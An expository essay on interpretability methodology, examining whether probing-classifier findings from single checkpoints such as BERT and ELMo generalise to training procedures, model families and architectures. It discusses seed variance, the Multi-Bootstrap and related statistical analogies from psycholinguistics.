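# Whether probing conclusions about trained models generalise to architectures and training procedures

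## What a probing result describes

A neural network for language turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer until it can make a prediction, such as the next word. The intermediate lists are the network's activations. Training produces them without labels, so researchers need a way to find out what information they hold. One of the most common is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its only input and learns to predict a property the researcher has chosen, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the network "encodes" the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces it to studies of word vectors from 2015. It soon spread to translation systems, sentence representations and image models.

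Researchers often probe only one or a few trained networks, but their conclusions tend to be broader, such as "BERT encodes syntax" (BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018) or "transformers keep their most useful features in the middle layers" (the transformer is the network design behind most current language models). These conclusions are inferred from the few networks tested, and the inference can fail in several ways.

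### One experiment, step by step

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), for example, examines part of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo is recurrent, meaning it processes a sentence one word at a time and retains information from the words already processed. Hewitt and Liang used a released copy of ELMo, trained on 5.5 billion words, without changing its weights. They fed it sentences from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each word, they kept only the vector h from ELMo's first recurrent layer.

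The probe was a linear classifier. It multiplied h by a matrix A, added a vector b, and turned the 45 resulting numbers into probabilities, one per tag. Training on 39,832 sentences adjusted only A and b. The probe chose the right tag for 97.2 percent of words in sentences it had not trained on.

For comparison, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained a linear probe for the same corpus on GloVe vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, and got 90.49 percent. Most of the tagging accuracy is therefore available from word identity alone, and a contextual model like ELMo can add fewer than ten points.

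Belinkov gives a notation for these experiments. The original model f, trained on a dataset D_O, maps an input x to an output. Its activations at layer l are f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to the property z, and researchers train and test it on a probing dataset D_P, which pairs inputs with their values of z. The result is a score, PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). In the example, f is the released ELMo, D_O is the 5.5 billion words it was trained on, g is the linear classifier, and D_P is the Penn Treebank.

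The score depends on all four, but a researcher usually controls only the probe and the labelled corpus, which are easy to change. The model f comes already trained, and nobody can change its training dataset D_O while keeping f, because the weights of f depend on D_O. The weights also depend on chance, since training starts from random weights and runs through the data in a random order. The notation has no separate symbol for this randomness and includes it in f.

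### Accuracy, selectivity and description length

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the simplest score, but a flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself. If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe can memorise a tag for each word and do well, whatever else the activations contain.

Hewitt and Liang built control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb every time it occurs. Then they trained the same kind of probe to predict the invented tags. These tags have no linguistic basis, so the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The linear probe reached 97.2 on real tags and 71.2 on invented ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one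 hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags may come more from the probe than from ELMo.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, measured in bits. Suppose one person has the activations and the labels, and a second person has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the first must send for the second to recover every label. If both already had a probe that assigns probability p(y|x) to each label y given its activations x, this would be the sum of −log₂ p(y|x) over all examples. But the second person does not have the trained probe, so the description length also includes the bits needed to convey it. A low value means that the information is easy to extract.

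Voita and Titov estimate description length in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, based on how far training moved them from a distribution that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. With the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both parties train the same probe on that block, so the weights never have to be sent, and use it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. The code is short if the probe picks up the pattern from few examples.

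On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5 percent accuracy on the real tags and 91.9 percent on the invented tags, a difference of less than six points. Description length, measured with a variational code, was more than five times greater for the invented tags (470 kilobits against 85). On the layer below, which represents words without their context, accuracy was higher for the invented tags (96.3 percent against 93.7), but their description length was still greater (267 kilobits against 163).

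Different scores can rank the layers of a single network differently. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer also does better on description length, which is shorter there (85 kilobits against 103). Even the accuracy ranking can change with the random seed. When Voita and Titov retrained their probe with different seeds, the first layer was ahead by 0.17 points in one run and the second by 0.10 in another. A claim such as "part of speech is strongest in layer 1" therefore needs to name the score, even when it concerns one copy of one model.

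Selectivity and description length correct for what the probe can do by itself. Belinkov writes both as functions of the same model f and training set D_O as before, so neither shows whether the conclusion extends to other models. Retraining the probe with new seeds has the same limit. ELMo stayed fixed throughout, so the spread between runs measures the probe's instability and doesn't show how a second ELMo would have turned out.

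A high score also does not establish that the network uses the property in its own predictions. Belinkov reviews intervention studies with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and found that the model then handled subject-verb agreement better, which suggests that it used the information the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score does not necessarily make language modelling much worse. This problem is separate from generalisation, because showing that a property can be decoded from every transformer would not establish whether any of them uses it. Below, "encodes z" means only that a probe can extract z from the activations better than suitable baselines would suggest.

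### From one checkpoint to "transformers"

"BERT" can refer to a file, a recipe or a group of models, and writers often don't say which they mean. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact that an experiment tests from the procedure that created it. Their project provides examples of most of the terms needed to make this distinction.

A probing study tests only checkpoints, which are saved sets of a model's weights. Sellam and colleagues trained a BERT model in 25 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, in this case the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They saved the final weights from every run and 28 intermediate states from five of the runs, and released 165 checkpoints in all.

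All 25 runs used the same training procedure, which consists of the architecture, the training data, the objective (what the network learns to predict), the method for drawing initial weights, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The architecture is the design of the network apart from its weights and data, in this case a transformer with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A model family is a set of models that share a name and most of a recipe and differ mainly in size or version. BERT's base and large models form one family. Pythia is another, and includes models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters trained on the same data.

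With these terms the possible conclusions of a probing study form a ladder.

| Claim | What it adds | What a study must vary to support it |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint encodes z | The assumption that one probe and one labelled dataset stand for z in general | Probe and probing dataset |
| This training procedure produces models that encode z | Runs of the same recipe that nobody tested, or that nobody ever carried out | Random seed |
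| This model family encodes z | Other sizes and versions | Size, and whatever else changed between versions |
| This architecture encodes z | Training on other data and with other objectives | Training data and objective |
| Transformers encode z | Every design of the transformer type, whatever its depth, attention pattern or training | All of the above, and the details of the design |

A study that claims transformers encode z *because* they are transformers, or that they encode it better than recurrent networks do, also needs networks of another type, trained in the same way.

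The steps differ in kind as well as in size. For a training procedure, the untested cases are clearly further runs, and anyone with the money can sample one at random by choosing a new seed. There is no comparable way to sample from "transformers". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a problem of samples and populations. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, parameters and training dataset, and points out that the field has not settled what a representative sample of language models would be. The released models are the ones that companies and universities found worth training, so they are not a random sample. Trott writes about attention heads and circuits (small groups of components that carry out a function together), but probing studies have the same difficulty because they also examine model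 instances.

Trott also asks what exactly is supposed to carry over, which the ladder leaves open. A component might recur in another model in the sense that something there does the same job. In a stronger sense, it might sit at the same depth, appear at the same point in training, or occupy the same region of the network's internal space. Probing results differ in a similar way. The claim that part of speech is decodable somewhere in other networks is weaker than the claim that it is most decodable halfway up.

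Liu and colleagues found that linear probes could predict part of speech well from every contextual model they tried, but the best layer varied between architectures. It was near the middle in BERT, at the 6th of 12 layers in the base version and tied between the 13th and 14th of 24 in the large one. In a six-layer transformer version of ELMo, it was the first. The differences between neighbouring layers were small, often about a tenth of a point, and each model was a single checkpoint, so even the pattern within BERT is tentative.

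### BERT and GPT-2

Comparing models seems to offer a way to generalise from individual trained models to architectures and training procedures. Suppose a part-of-speech probe scores higher on BERT than on GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. Both are transformers. What would the difference in scores be evidence of?

The models differ in attention pattern. BERT conditions on the words to the left and right in all layers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), while GPT-2 conditions only on what came before. This could easily matter for part of speech. "Light" is an adjective in "the light rain" and a noun in "the light fades", but a left-to-right model has exactly the same activation at "light" in both.

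BERT and GPT-2 also differ in their training objectives. BERT is trained to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another, while GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word. This difference is hard to separate from the previous one, because predicting the next word is trivial for a network that can already attend to that word.

BERT and GPT-2 also differ in their training data. Liu and colleagues report that BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books and English Wikipedia. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, a collection of web pages that Radford, Wu and colleagues assembled for the purpose in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. WebText contained slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, and they removed every Wikipedia page from it. A probing dataset drawn from Wikipedia would therefore resemble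 one of BERT's two sources but lie outside GPT-2's training data.

The models also use different tokenisers, which cut text into the units that a model processes. BERT uses WordPiece and GPT-2 uses a form of byte pair encoding, so the same word may be one unit for one model and three for the other. When a word is split, the researcher has to decide which unit's activations represent it, and Liu and colleagues used those of the last unit.

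Any of these differences could produce the gap, alone or in combination, and some could partly cancel each other out. A single pair of scores is not enough to determine how much each one contributes. More labelled sentences or a better probe would make the measurement of the gap more precise but would not identify its cause.

Liu and colleagues' paper contains a real case of this, with GPT-2's predecessor in place of GPT-2. On the Penn Treebank, the best layer of BERT's base version scored 96.95, and the best layer of OpenAI's 2018 transformer scored 93.82. Liu and colleagues note that the OpenAI model trailed across their tasks and was the only one trained purely left to right, which they say "reaffirms" the importance of using context from both sides. They add that it was also the only model trained on lowercased text, which hurts tasks such as recognising names. By their description, it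 was also trained on less data than BERT, with 800 million tokens of books against 3.3 billion tokens from books and Wikipedia. The "light" example shows why direction is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the comparison does not separate its effect from those of lowercasing and training data.

For this task and these checkpoints, knowing that a model is a transformer is little help in predicting its score. The transformer version of ELMo scored 97.09, so the three transformers span more than three points. The two recurrent versions of ELMo, trained on the same newswire text, scored 97.26 and 97.31, both within a quarter of a point of the transformer version.

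### Where the concern comes from

In discussing datasets and tasks in his review, Belinkov observes that models tend to come with different training datasets, so statements about models get mixed up with facts about data. He credits Liu and colleagues with acknowledging that conclusions hold only for existing trained models, not for general architectures.

The passage Belinkov appears to have in mind is milder than that. Liu and colleagues, including Belinkov himself, introduce their comparison by saying that the models differ in many respects and that it is "outside the scope of this work to control for all differences between them". They probe the models available to them and leave a more systematic comparison of training regimes and architectures to future work. The passage limits the study's scope without specifying which conclusions readers should not draw, so the stricter rule is better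 credited to Belinkov's review.

Elsewhere in the 2019 paper, Liu and colleagues go well beyond the models they tested and make a claim about recurrent networks and transformers in general. They write in the abstract that higher layers of recurrent networks are more task-specific, while transformer layers do not show the same steady trend. The supporting experiment measured how well each layer could serve the original language-modelling task in three checkpoints, two recurrent and one transformer. The comparison was a good one because the three models differ only in architecture, but it still involved one training run per model, one training corpus and one objective.

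Belinkov also wrote that it would help to train different architectures on the same dataset, or one architecture on different datasets. Liu and colleagues had already done something close to the second when they kept the architecture and the text fixed and changed the pretraining task. In 2021 Belinkov found little work of this kind, and he thought the effects of the probing dataset's size and composition were also poorly studied.

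His discussion of datasets does not cover the random seed, which Sellam and colleagues studied in the same year. They attribute researchers' reliance on a few public checkpoints to the cost of training. One of their 25 runs used 16 of Google's specialised processors for about four and a half days. A researcher who downloads the finished weights avoids that expense but gets only one of the models the procedure could have produced.

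## The statistics of inferring from a few checkpoints to a training procedure

A claim about a training procedure covers runs that nobody has carried out. To support such a claim, a researcher has to use a few checkpoints to estimate a property of all the checkpoints the procedure could have produced, much as a pollster uses a few hundred interviews to estimate the views of a country.

Each random seed s produces one checkpoint, and L(s) is the score that checkpoint would get on an unlimited supply of test items. In a probing study, this would be the accuracy of a probe trained on the checkpoint's activations. Because L(s) varies from seed to seed, Sellam and colleagues aim to estimate its average over all possible seeds, written μ here. Researchers can't observe μ directly, but they can score each of n_s checkpoints on the same n_x test items and average the results to get an estimate, μ̂.

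### Seeds and test items as separate samples

The estimate can miss the target because the checkpoints are only a sample of the possible runs, and also because the items are only a sample of the possible items. To separate these errors, write the score of checkpoint s on item x as a sum:

ℓ(s, x) = μ + a_s + b_x + c_sx

Here a_s is how far checkpoint s is above or below the average checkpoint over all items, and b_x is how far item x is easier or harder than the average item. The remainder, c_sx, is the interaction. It covers cases such as a checkpoint that fails on a sentence most other checkpoints get right. If the seeds and the items are independent random draws, the variance of the estimate is

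Var(μ̂) = σ_s²/n_s + σ_x²/n_x + σ_sx²/(n_s n_x)

where σ_s², σ_x² and σ_sx² are the variances of a, b and c. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the miss, is the square root of this sum.

Adding test items shrinks the item and interaction terms but not the seed term, σ_s²/n_s. Suppose a recipe produces checkpoints with an average accuracy of 85 percent and a seed variance of 5 (a standard deviation of about 2.2 points). With one checkpoint, the standard error is 2.26 points on 10,000 items and 2.24 on a million. With five checkpoints and 10,000 items, it falls to about 1.

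Researchers also cannot estimate the size of the seed term from one checkpoint. Every score from that checkpoint contains the same a_s, so even a huge test set lets them estimate only the sum μ + a_s, not its two parts. A checkpoint that scores 85 might be a typical result of a recipe that averages 85, or an unlucky result of one that averages 88. The spread of its scores across items reflects only b and c, so an error bar computed from that spread leaves out the seed term, and a reader could not detect the omission from the data.

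### A worked example

Suppose two training procedures, A and B, each run with five seeds, and a probe gets these accuracies on the resulting checkpoints:

| Procedure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 86 | 85 | 88 | 82 | 85 |
| B | 86 | 87 | 84 | 89 | 84 | 86 |

B is ahead by 1 point on average. The sample variance of the five scores is 5 for A and 4.5 for B, so the standard error of the difference is √(5/5 + 4.5/5), or about 1.4 points. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −2.2 to 4.2 points, so we can't tell from these ten runs which procedure is better.

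Now suppose that each procedure has only one public checkpoint, A's fifth run and B's fourth. A researcher tests each on 10,000 independent items, and they score 82% and 89%. If the researcher treats each item as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is √(0.82 × 0.18/10,000 + 0.89 × 0.11/10,000), or about 0.5 points. The 7-point gap is about 14 standard errors, and the researcher would report it with great confidence.

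That confidence is justified for the two checkpoints, since B's fourth run is better than A's fifth. But it is badly misleading about the procedures, because the gap between those two runs is seven times the difference in means. If the public checkpoints had been A's fourth run and B's third, the same calculation would have put A ahead by 4 points, or eight standard errors. B leads in 14 of the 25 possible pairings, A leads in 8, and 3 are ties.

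### Why runs of one recipe can differ

The seed term may be too large to ignore, even though runs of one recipe usually end up about equally good at the task they trained on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as its training data. Arbitrary choices such as the seed then determine which model it returns, and the models may behave differently on anything the training task does not test.

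They tested this with five copies of BERT's large version that differed only in their pretraining seed. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on one of the standard test sets. Scores varied much more on most of the stress tests, which use inputs designed to defeat shortcuts or add distractions such as misspellings. A model's rank on the standard test set barely predicted its rank on HANS, a stress test in which word overlap is a poor guide to the answer (the rank correlation was 0.07). Checking that two runs perform equally well on the main task would therefore not have revealed differences in how they perform on HANS.

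The same five copies, without any fine-tuning, also differed on StereoSet, which measures how far a language model prefers stereotyped completions of a sentence to unstereotyped ones and to nonsense. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, which included versions of GPT-2, XLNet and BERT. Ranking those architectures by their leaderboard scores would therefore have meant relying on smaller differences than changing the seed produced within BERT.

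Five copies give only a rough idea of the spread, and these scores are for a model's predictions, which may not vary as much as probe scores do. The five copies agreed more closely on telling sensible completions from nonsense, which is close to what BERT trains on, than on preferring stereotypes. By analogy, probe scores might vary less between seeds for properties that directly help predict words than for properties the objective barely constrains. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a single stress-test result describes a checkpoint, and that claims about architectures or learning algorithms need several seeds.

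### The Multi-Bootstrap

Applying the variance formula requires estimates of all three variances, and it assumes a score that is a simple average over items. Sellam and colleagues offer a more general method, the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates the drawing of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the sample already in hand. Theirs does this for seeds and test items at once:

1. Arrange the model's predictions in a table with one row per test item and one column per seed.
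2. Draw n_s columns at random with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Separately draw n_x rows in the same way.
4. Score each drawn column on the drawn rows, and average over the columns.
5. Repeat many times (1,000 in their experiments). The spread of these averages around μ̂ approximates the spread of μ̂ around μ.

Drawing whole columns and rows keeps together the predictions that share a checkpoint or an item. Drawing individual cells instead would treat 25 checkpoints tested on 720 items as 18,000 independent observations, and the estimated error would be far too small. Probing studies have another source of randomness within each checkpoint, because the probe itself starts from random weights. Sellam and colleagues average over a source of this kind, so following them, a researcher would train several probes per checkpoint and use their mean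 score.

They prove that the approximation becomes exact as the numbers of seeds and items grow together. With few seeds, it is less accurate and tends to underestimate the uncertainty. For the ten runs above, redrawing the seeds gives a standard error of 1.23 points, compared with 1.38 from the usual formula. With a single seed, the method fails because every redraw returns the same column, so the estimated seed error is zero.

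How to resample training runs depends on what the researcher is comparing the recipe with. If it is a single number, such as human accuracy or the score of one released model, the researcher can compute an interval for the recipe's score from many seeds and check whether the number falls inside it. Sellam and colleagues compared their recipe with the original BERT checkpoint this way on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test. Their 25 reproductions scored higher on average, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 2.9 points for the difference. This shows that their recipe outperforms that checkpoint, but not how other runs of the original recipe would have scored.

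A researcher who can apply a change to every checkpoint can use a paired design, comparing each checkpoint before and after. The bootstrap then draws the same seeds and items for both versions, so variation between checkpoints largely cancels. If each of B's runs in the worked example had started from the corresponding checkpoint of A, the differences would be 2, 1, −1, 1 and 2 points, and their mean would have a standard error of about 0.55 instead of 1.4. In an actual experiment with five seeds, doubling BERT's training from one to two million steps raised accuracy on MultiNLI by only 0.7 points, but the gain was so consistent that the p-value (here, the share of redraws in which the difference has the opposite sign) was below 0.001. On RTE, a related task, the gain was larger, at 1.1 points, but the p-value was 0.141, so it could easily have been chance.

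Two architectures cannot start from the same checkpoint, so comparing them requires an unpaired design. The bootstrap draws seeds separately for each architecture but uses the same test items for both. This treats the two sets of seed errors as unrelated, which makes the result conservative unless the errors are negatively correlated. Researchers could compare BERT with GPT-2 this way, since the Mistral project released ten retrained GPT-2 models in 2021. However, the comparison would be between two whole recipes and would not show which of their differences was responsible for the result.

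### Gender bias in 25 BERT models

Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method on coreference, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. They froze each of their 25 BERT checkpoints and trained a small two-layer network on its activations. They call this a coreference system, but it is built like a probe, so the results are especially relevant here.

The test set, Winogender, has 720 sentences made from templates, with 60 occupations and male, female or neutral pronouns. For each occupation, they measured how strongly the system's answers favoured one gender, then correlated this with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. A correlation near 1 means that the system's bias closely follows employment patterns, and one near 0 means that it does not follow them.

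Accuracy hardly varied between checkpoints (62.6 ± 1.2 percent), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one checkpoint could have reported that BERT has almost no occupational gender bias or that it has a strong one, depending on the checkpoint.

Part of this range comes from the small network, which also has a random start. Sellam and colleagues trained it five times on each checkpoint, and the five-run averages still varied by plus or minus 0.11. They would have varied by about 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new networks on each of a few checkpoints. Seed 0 averaged 0.368 and seed 1 averaged 0.571, a difference with a p-value of 0.009. These two checkpoints do differ, but they came from the same recipe, so the same test on one checkpoint from each of two architectures could find a difference even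 if architecture had no effect.

Next they tried to reduce the bias with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the gendered pronouns swapped. Training each checkpoint on such data for another 50,000 steps lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261. Because the comparison was paired, the effect was clear despite the large differences between seeds (p = 0.001).

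They also trained 25 new models on the augmented data from the beginning. The average correlation was lower again, at 0.192 against 0.256 for the shorter treatment in this analysis. The new models had no partners among the old ones, so the comparison was unpaired. Its p-value depended heavily on what the bootstrap redrew:

| Redrawn | What could have been different | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | The training runs, with the same 60 occupations | 0.005 |
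| Occupations only | The occupations, with the same 50 checkpoints | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | Both | 0.132 |

Redrawing only the seeds would have suggested a clear benefit from augmenting the data throughout training. That would be a fair conclusion about these 60 occupations, but people who study gender bias care about occupations in general. When the occupations are redrawn too, the data neither establish a benefit nor rule one out. The occupations seem to contribute more of the uncertainty than the seeds, so testing more occupations might have helped more than training more models.

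The average over seeds is a natural target for scores, but many probing claims are closer to yes or no, such as "models from this procedure encode z". These claims depend on the share of runs that encode z, and a few successes give only a loose estimate of that share. If one run is tested and it encodes z, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of runs that fail to encode z is 95 percent. The bound falls to 45 percent with five successes out of five, and to 11 percent with 25 out of 25.

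### Earlier versions of the problem

Psychologists who study language met this problem long before anyone probed a neural network. In a typical experiment, 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs to test whether people read nouns faster. Researchers used to treat the people as a sample and the words as fixed. Herbert Clark argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that the words are a sample too. If a few of the chosen nouns happen to be easy, every participant will read them quickly, and recruiting more participants will only make this chance difference look more certain.

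Clark wanted words to be treated as a random factor. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a later study of reasoning, explains that the levels of a random factor are a sample from a larger population to which the researcher intends to generalise. Participants and words are crossed random factors because every participant sees every word. Seeds and test items are crossed in the same way, because the checkpoint from each seed is tested on every item.

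Clark's remedy was to compute one test statistic across participants, F1, and another across words, F2, and combine them as F1 × F2/(F1 + F2). If both are 5, each passes the usual threshold of about 4, but the combined value is only 2.5. Similarly, the p-values in the gender-bias comparison are lower for each factor alone than for both together. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one of the factors gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Forster and Dickinson also found that the combined statistic is too cautious when words differ little from each other.

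In *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) acknowledge that Clark's critique changed practice, though they thought many researchers had misunderstood it. Matching words carefully across conditions removes much of the danger Clark identified. Testing two models on identical sentences has a similar benefit in probing studies, because a sentence that is easy for both gives neither an advantage. But no choice of sentences protects against drawing a checkpoint that is unrepresentative of its training procedure.

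*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) separates questions about a classifier from questions about a learning algorithm. A company that builds one trained classifier into every blood-cell sorter it sells needs to know how good that classifier is. A company that sells an e-mail program whose junk filter trains on each user's mail needs to choose a learning algorithm, because the classifiers its customers will use do not exist yet. Likewise, someone who plans to use one particular BERT checkpoint can rely on a study of that checkpoint, but a claim about how BERT models turn out also covers future training runs.

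Dietterich lists four sources of random variation that a comparison of algorithms has to allow for: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm (such as the initial weights of a neural network) and mislabelled test items. A larger test set helps with the variation from test data and labelling errors. The researcher has to run the algorithm several times to account for the variation from training data and internal randomness.

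One popular test that skips this step is McNemar's. Each algorithm is trained once, and the test counts the items that only one of the resulting classifiers gets wrong, n₀₁ for the first and n₁₀ for the second. The statistic is (|n₀₁ − n₁₀| − 1)²/(n₀₁ + n₁₀), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. If A's fifth checkpoint and B's fourth were tested on the same 10,000 items, the statistic would be at least 168. Dietterich warns that the test should be used only when one believes that the variation from training data and internal randomness is small. When an algorithm can be run ten times, he recommends a procedure that splits the data in half five times, trains on each half and tests on the other. For an algorithm that can run only once, McNemar's was the only one of the five tests he examined that had an acceptable rate of false positives. Pretraining a language model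 is often close to that situation, which makes his warning about small variation especially important.

His target is also broader than that of Sellam and colleagues, since it averages over new training sets as well as new random starts. All 25 of their BERT runs used the same text, so the runs support conclusions about a training procedure that includes that text, but not about BERT trained on a different three billion words.

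### The missing population

Because seeds come from a random number generator, the average over all of them is well defined. Trott describes a model instance by its architecture A, initial parameters θ and training dataset D. Of these, a new seed changes only θ. Trott calls the seeds of one model arguably the simplest possible population, and starts with them in an experiment on attention heads.

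A claim about an architecture holds only the architecture fixed. To define an architecture's average score, someone would have to specify how everything else varies: which datasets, objectives, sizes and learning rates count, and how much weight each gets. There is no agreed way to do this, and the answer can depend on the choice. Suppose a probe scores 90 on architecture A when the model trains on news and 80 when it trains on web pages, while architecture B scores 85 and 84. If both kinds of text count equally, A leads by half a point, but if news counts for 30 percent, B leads by 1.3 points. More seeds would make all four scores more precise but would not determine the right weights. Neither would collecting released models, since they are not a random sample.

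Some claims about architectures avoid the problem. The researcher can report the scores separately for each dataset and claim only that A did better on news and worse on web pages. One checkpoint can be enough to show that a transformer can encode z, or to refute the claim that all transformers do. A few claims follow from the design and need no sample. For example, a left-to-right model's activation at "light" cannot depend on the next word, whatever the model's weights and training text.

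## Retraining the same model with new random seeds

Several groups have retrained the same model, changing only the seed, to see whether a finding about one checkpoint holds for the next. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, found that two runs of BERT could yield opposite answers to the same question. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied fifty runs of another language model and described training as largely stable. These conclusions seem to conflict, probably in large part because the two groups measured different things.

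### Association tests on ten BERT models

Aribandi and colleagues trained the base and large versions of BERT five times each, changing only the seed. They then ran three tests for stereotypes and other associations, none of which involves training a probe.

Two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, use the model's predictions. The score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher likelihood than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 means no preference.

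The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, uses the model's activations. One version compares sentences that mention mental or physical diseases (sets X and Y) with sentences that mention temporary or permanent things (sets A and B). For the vector w of each disease sentence, it computes

s(w) = mean cosine between w and the vectors in A − mean cosine between w and the vectors in B

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over both sets. A positive effect means mental diseases lie relatively closer to the temporary things than physical diseases do.

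Across the five runs of one recipe, SEAT effect sizes often fell on both sides of zero, and a test could be statistically significant for some seeds but not for others. Two researchers could each have trained BERT once, followed the same steps and published opposite conclusions from such a test. Results from a single checkpoint also often differed depending on whether the formula used the vector for the whole sentence or the vector for the key word.

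After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the same models were much harder to tell apart. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Measure | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all 1,508 items | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 60.3 ± 1.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 105 items on religion | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 72.2 ± 2.1 |
| StereoSet, all 4,226 items | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 |
| StereoSet, 156 items on religion | 51.8 ± 2.8 | 54.4 ± 3.3 |
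| Accuracy on SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.3 |
| Accuracy on QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.1 ± 0.2 | 92.1 ± 0.3 |
| Accuracy on RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 71.3 ± 1.2 | 76.8 ± 1.8 |

Small tests would produce some of this spread even if the seed had no effect on a model's overall bias and only changed results on individual items at random. In that case, the standard deviation between runs for BERT-base on the 105 religion items in CrowS-Pairs could be at most √(0.689 × 0.311/105), or 4.5 points. The observed value was 8.0. On all of CrowS-Pairs, the limit is 1.3 points and the observed value was 2.8, so these runs do seem to differ in their overall preference for stereotypes. On all of StereoSet, the observed 0.7 is within the limit of 0.8, so random changes on individual items would be enough to explain it. Five runs give only a rough estimate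 of a standard deviation, but the comparison suggests that some of the variation between seeds does not reflect real differences between models.

Aribandi and colleagues advise practitioners to restrict a diagnostic result to the checkpoint it came from, which is sensible for anyone with one checkpoint. SEAT's erratic scores don't imply that probe scores are equally erratic, because SEAT compares a model's vectors directly, while a probe is trained afresh on each checkpoint. Aribandi and colleagues say that other kinds of diagnostic need their own study.

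### Probing fifty Pythia models

PolyPythias comes closer to a direct test of probing. The original Pythia family had one training run for each model size. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine more at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of ten seeds per size, with 154 checkpoints from each run. All the runs used the same text, about 300 billion tokens. A new seed changed the initial weights, the order of the documents and how the training software packed them into sequences.

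They probed for seven properties: part of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities, coreference, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. Their linear probe does not read a single layer. It reads a weighted mixture of all L layers,

h(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … + α_L h_L(x)

and training adjusts the weights α together with the classifier to minimise a variational description length. They report how well the probe classifies (as an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels) and a codelength ratio. This ratio compares the description length for the trained model with that for the same model before any training, so a value near zero means that training has made the property much easier to extract.

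Both scores began to improve around step 1,000. For most tasks they had levelled off by step 10,000, about 7 percent of the way through training, although the smallest models sometimes got worse later. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds.

The fifty runs give less precise evidence than one might expect about whether probe results generalise. The paper shows the spread of probe scores between seeds only as shading on a graph, without figures. It reports correlations of 0.99 for F1 and 0.98 for the codelength ratio, but these compare models of different sizes. A correlation between two learning curves also mostly reflects that both rise at the same time, so two runs could finish three points apart and still correlate almost perfectly.

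The results support the claim that models trained with this recipe come to encode these properties, and at a similar pace. They do not establish whether a one-point gap between two recipes is larger than the gap between two seeds. Researchers can calculate the gap between seeds themselves, since all the checkpoints are public.

The mixture of layers also hides differences between runs in where information is located. If part of speech were easiest to read from layer 3 in one run and from layer 4 in another, training the probe would increase a different α, and the score might not change.

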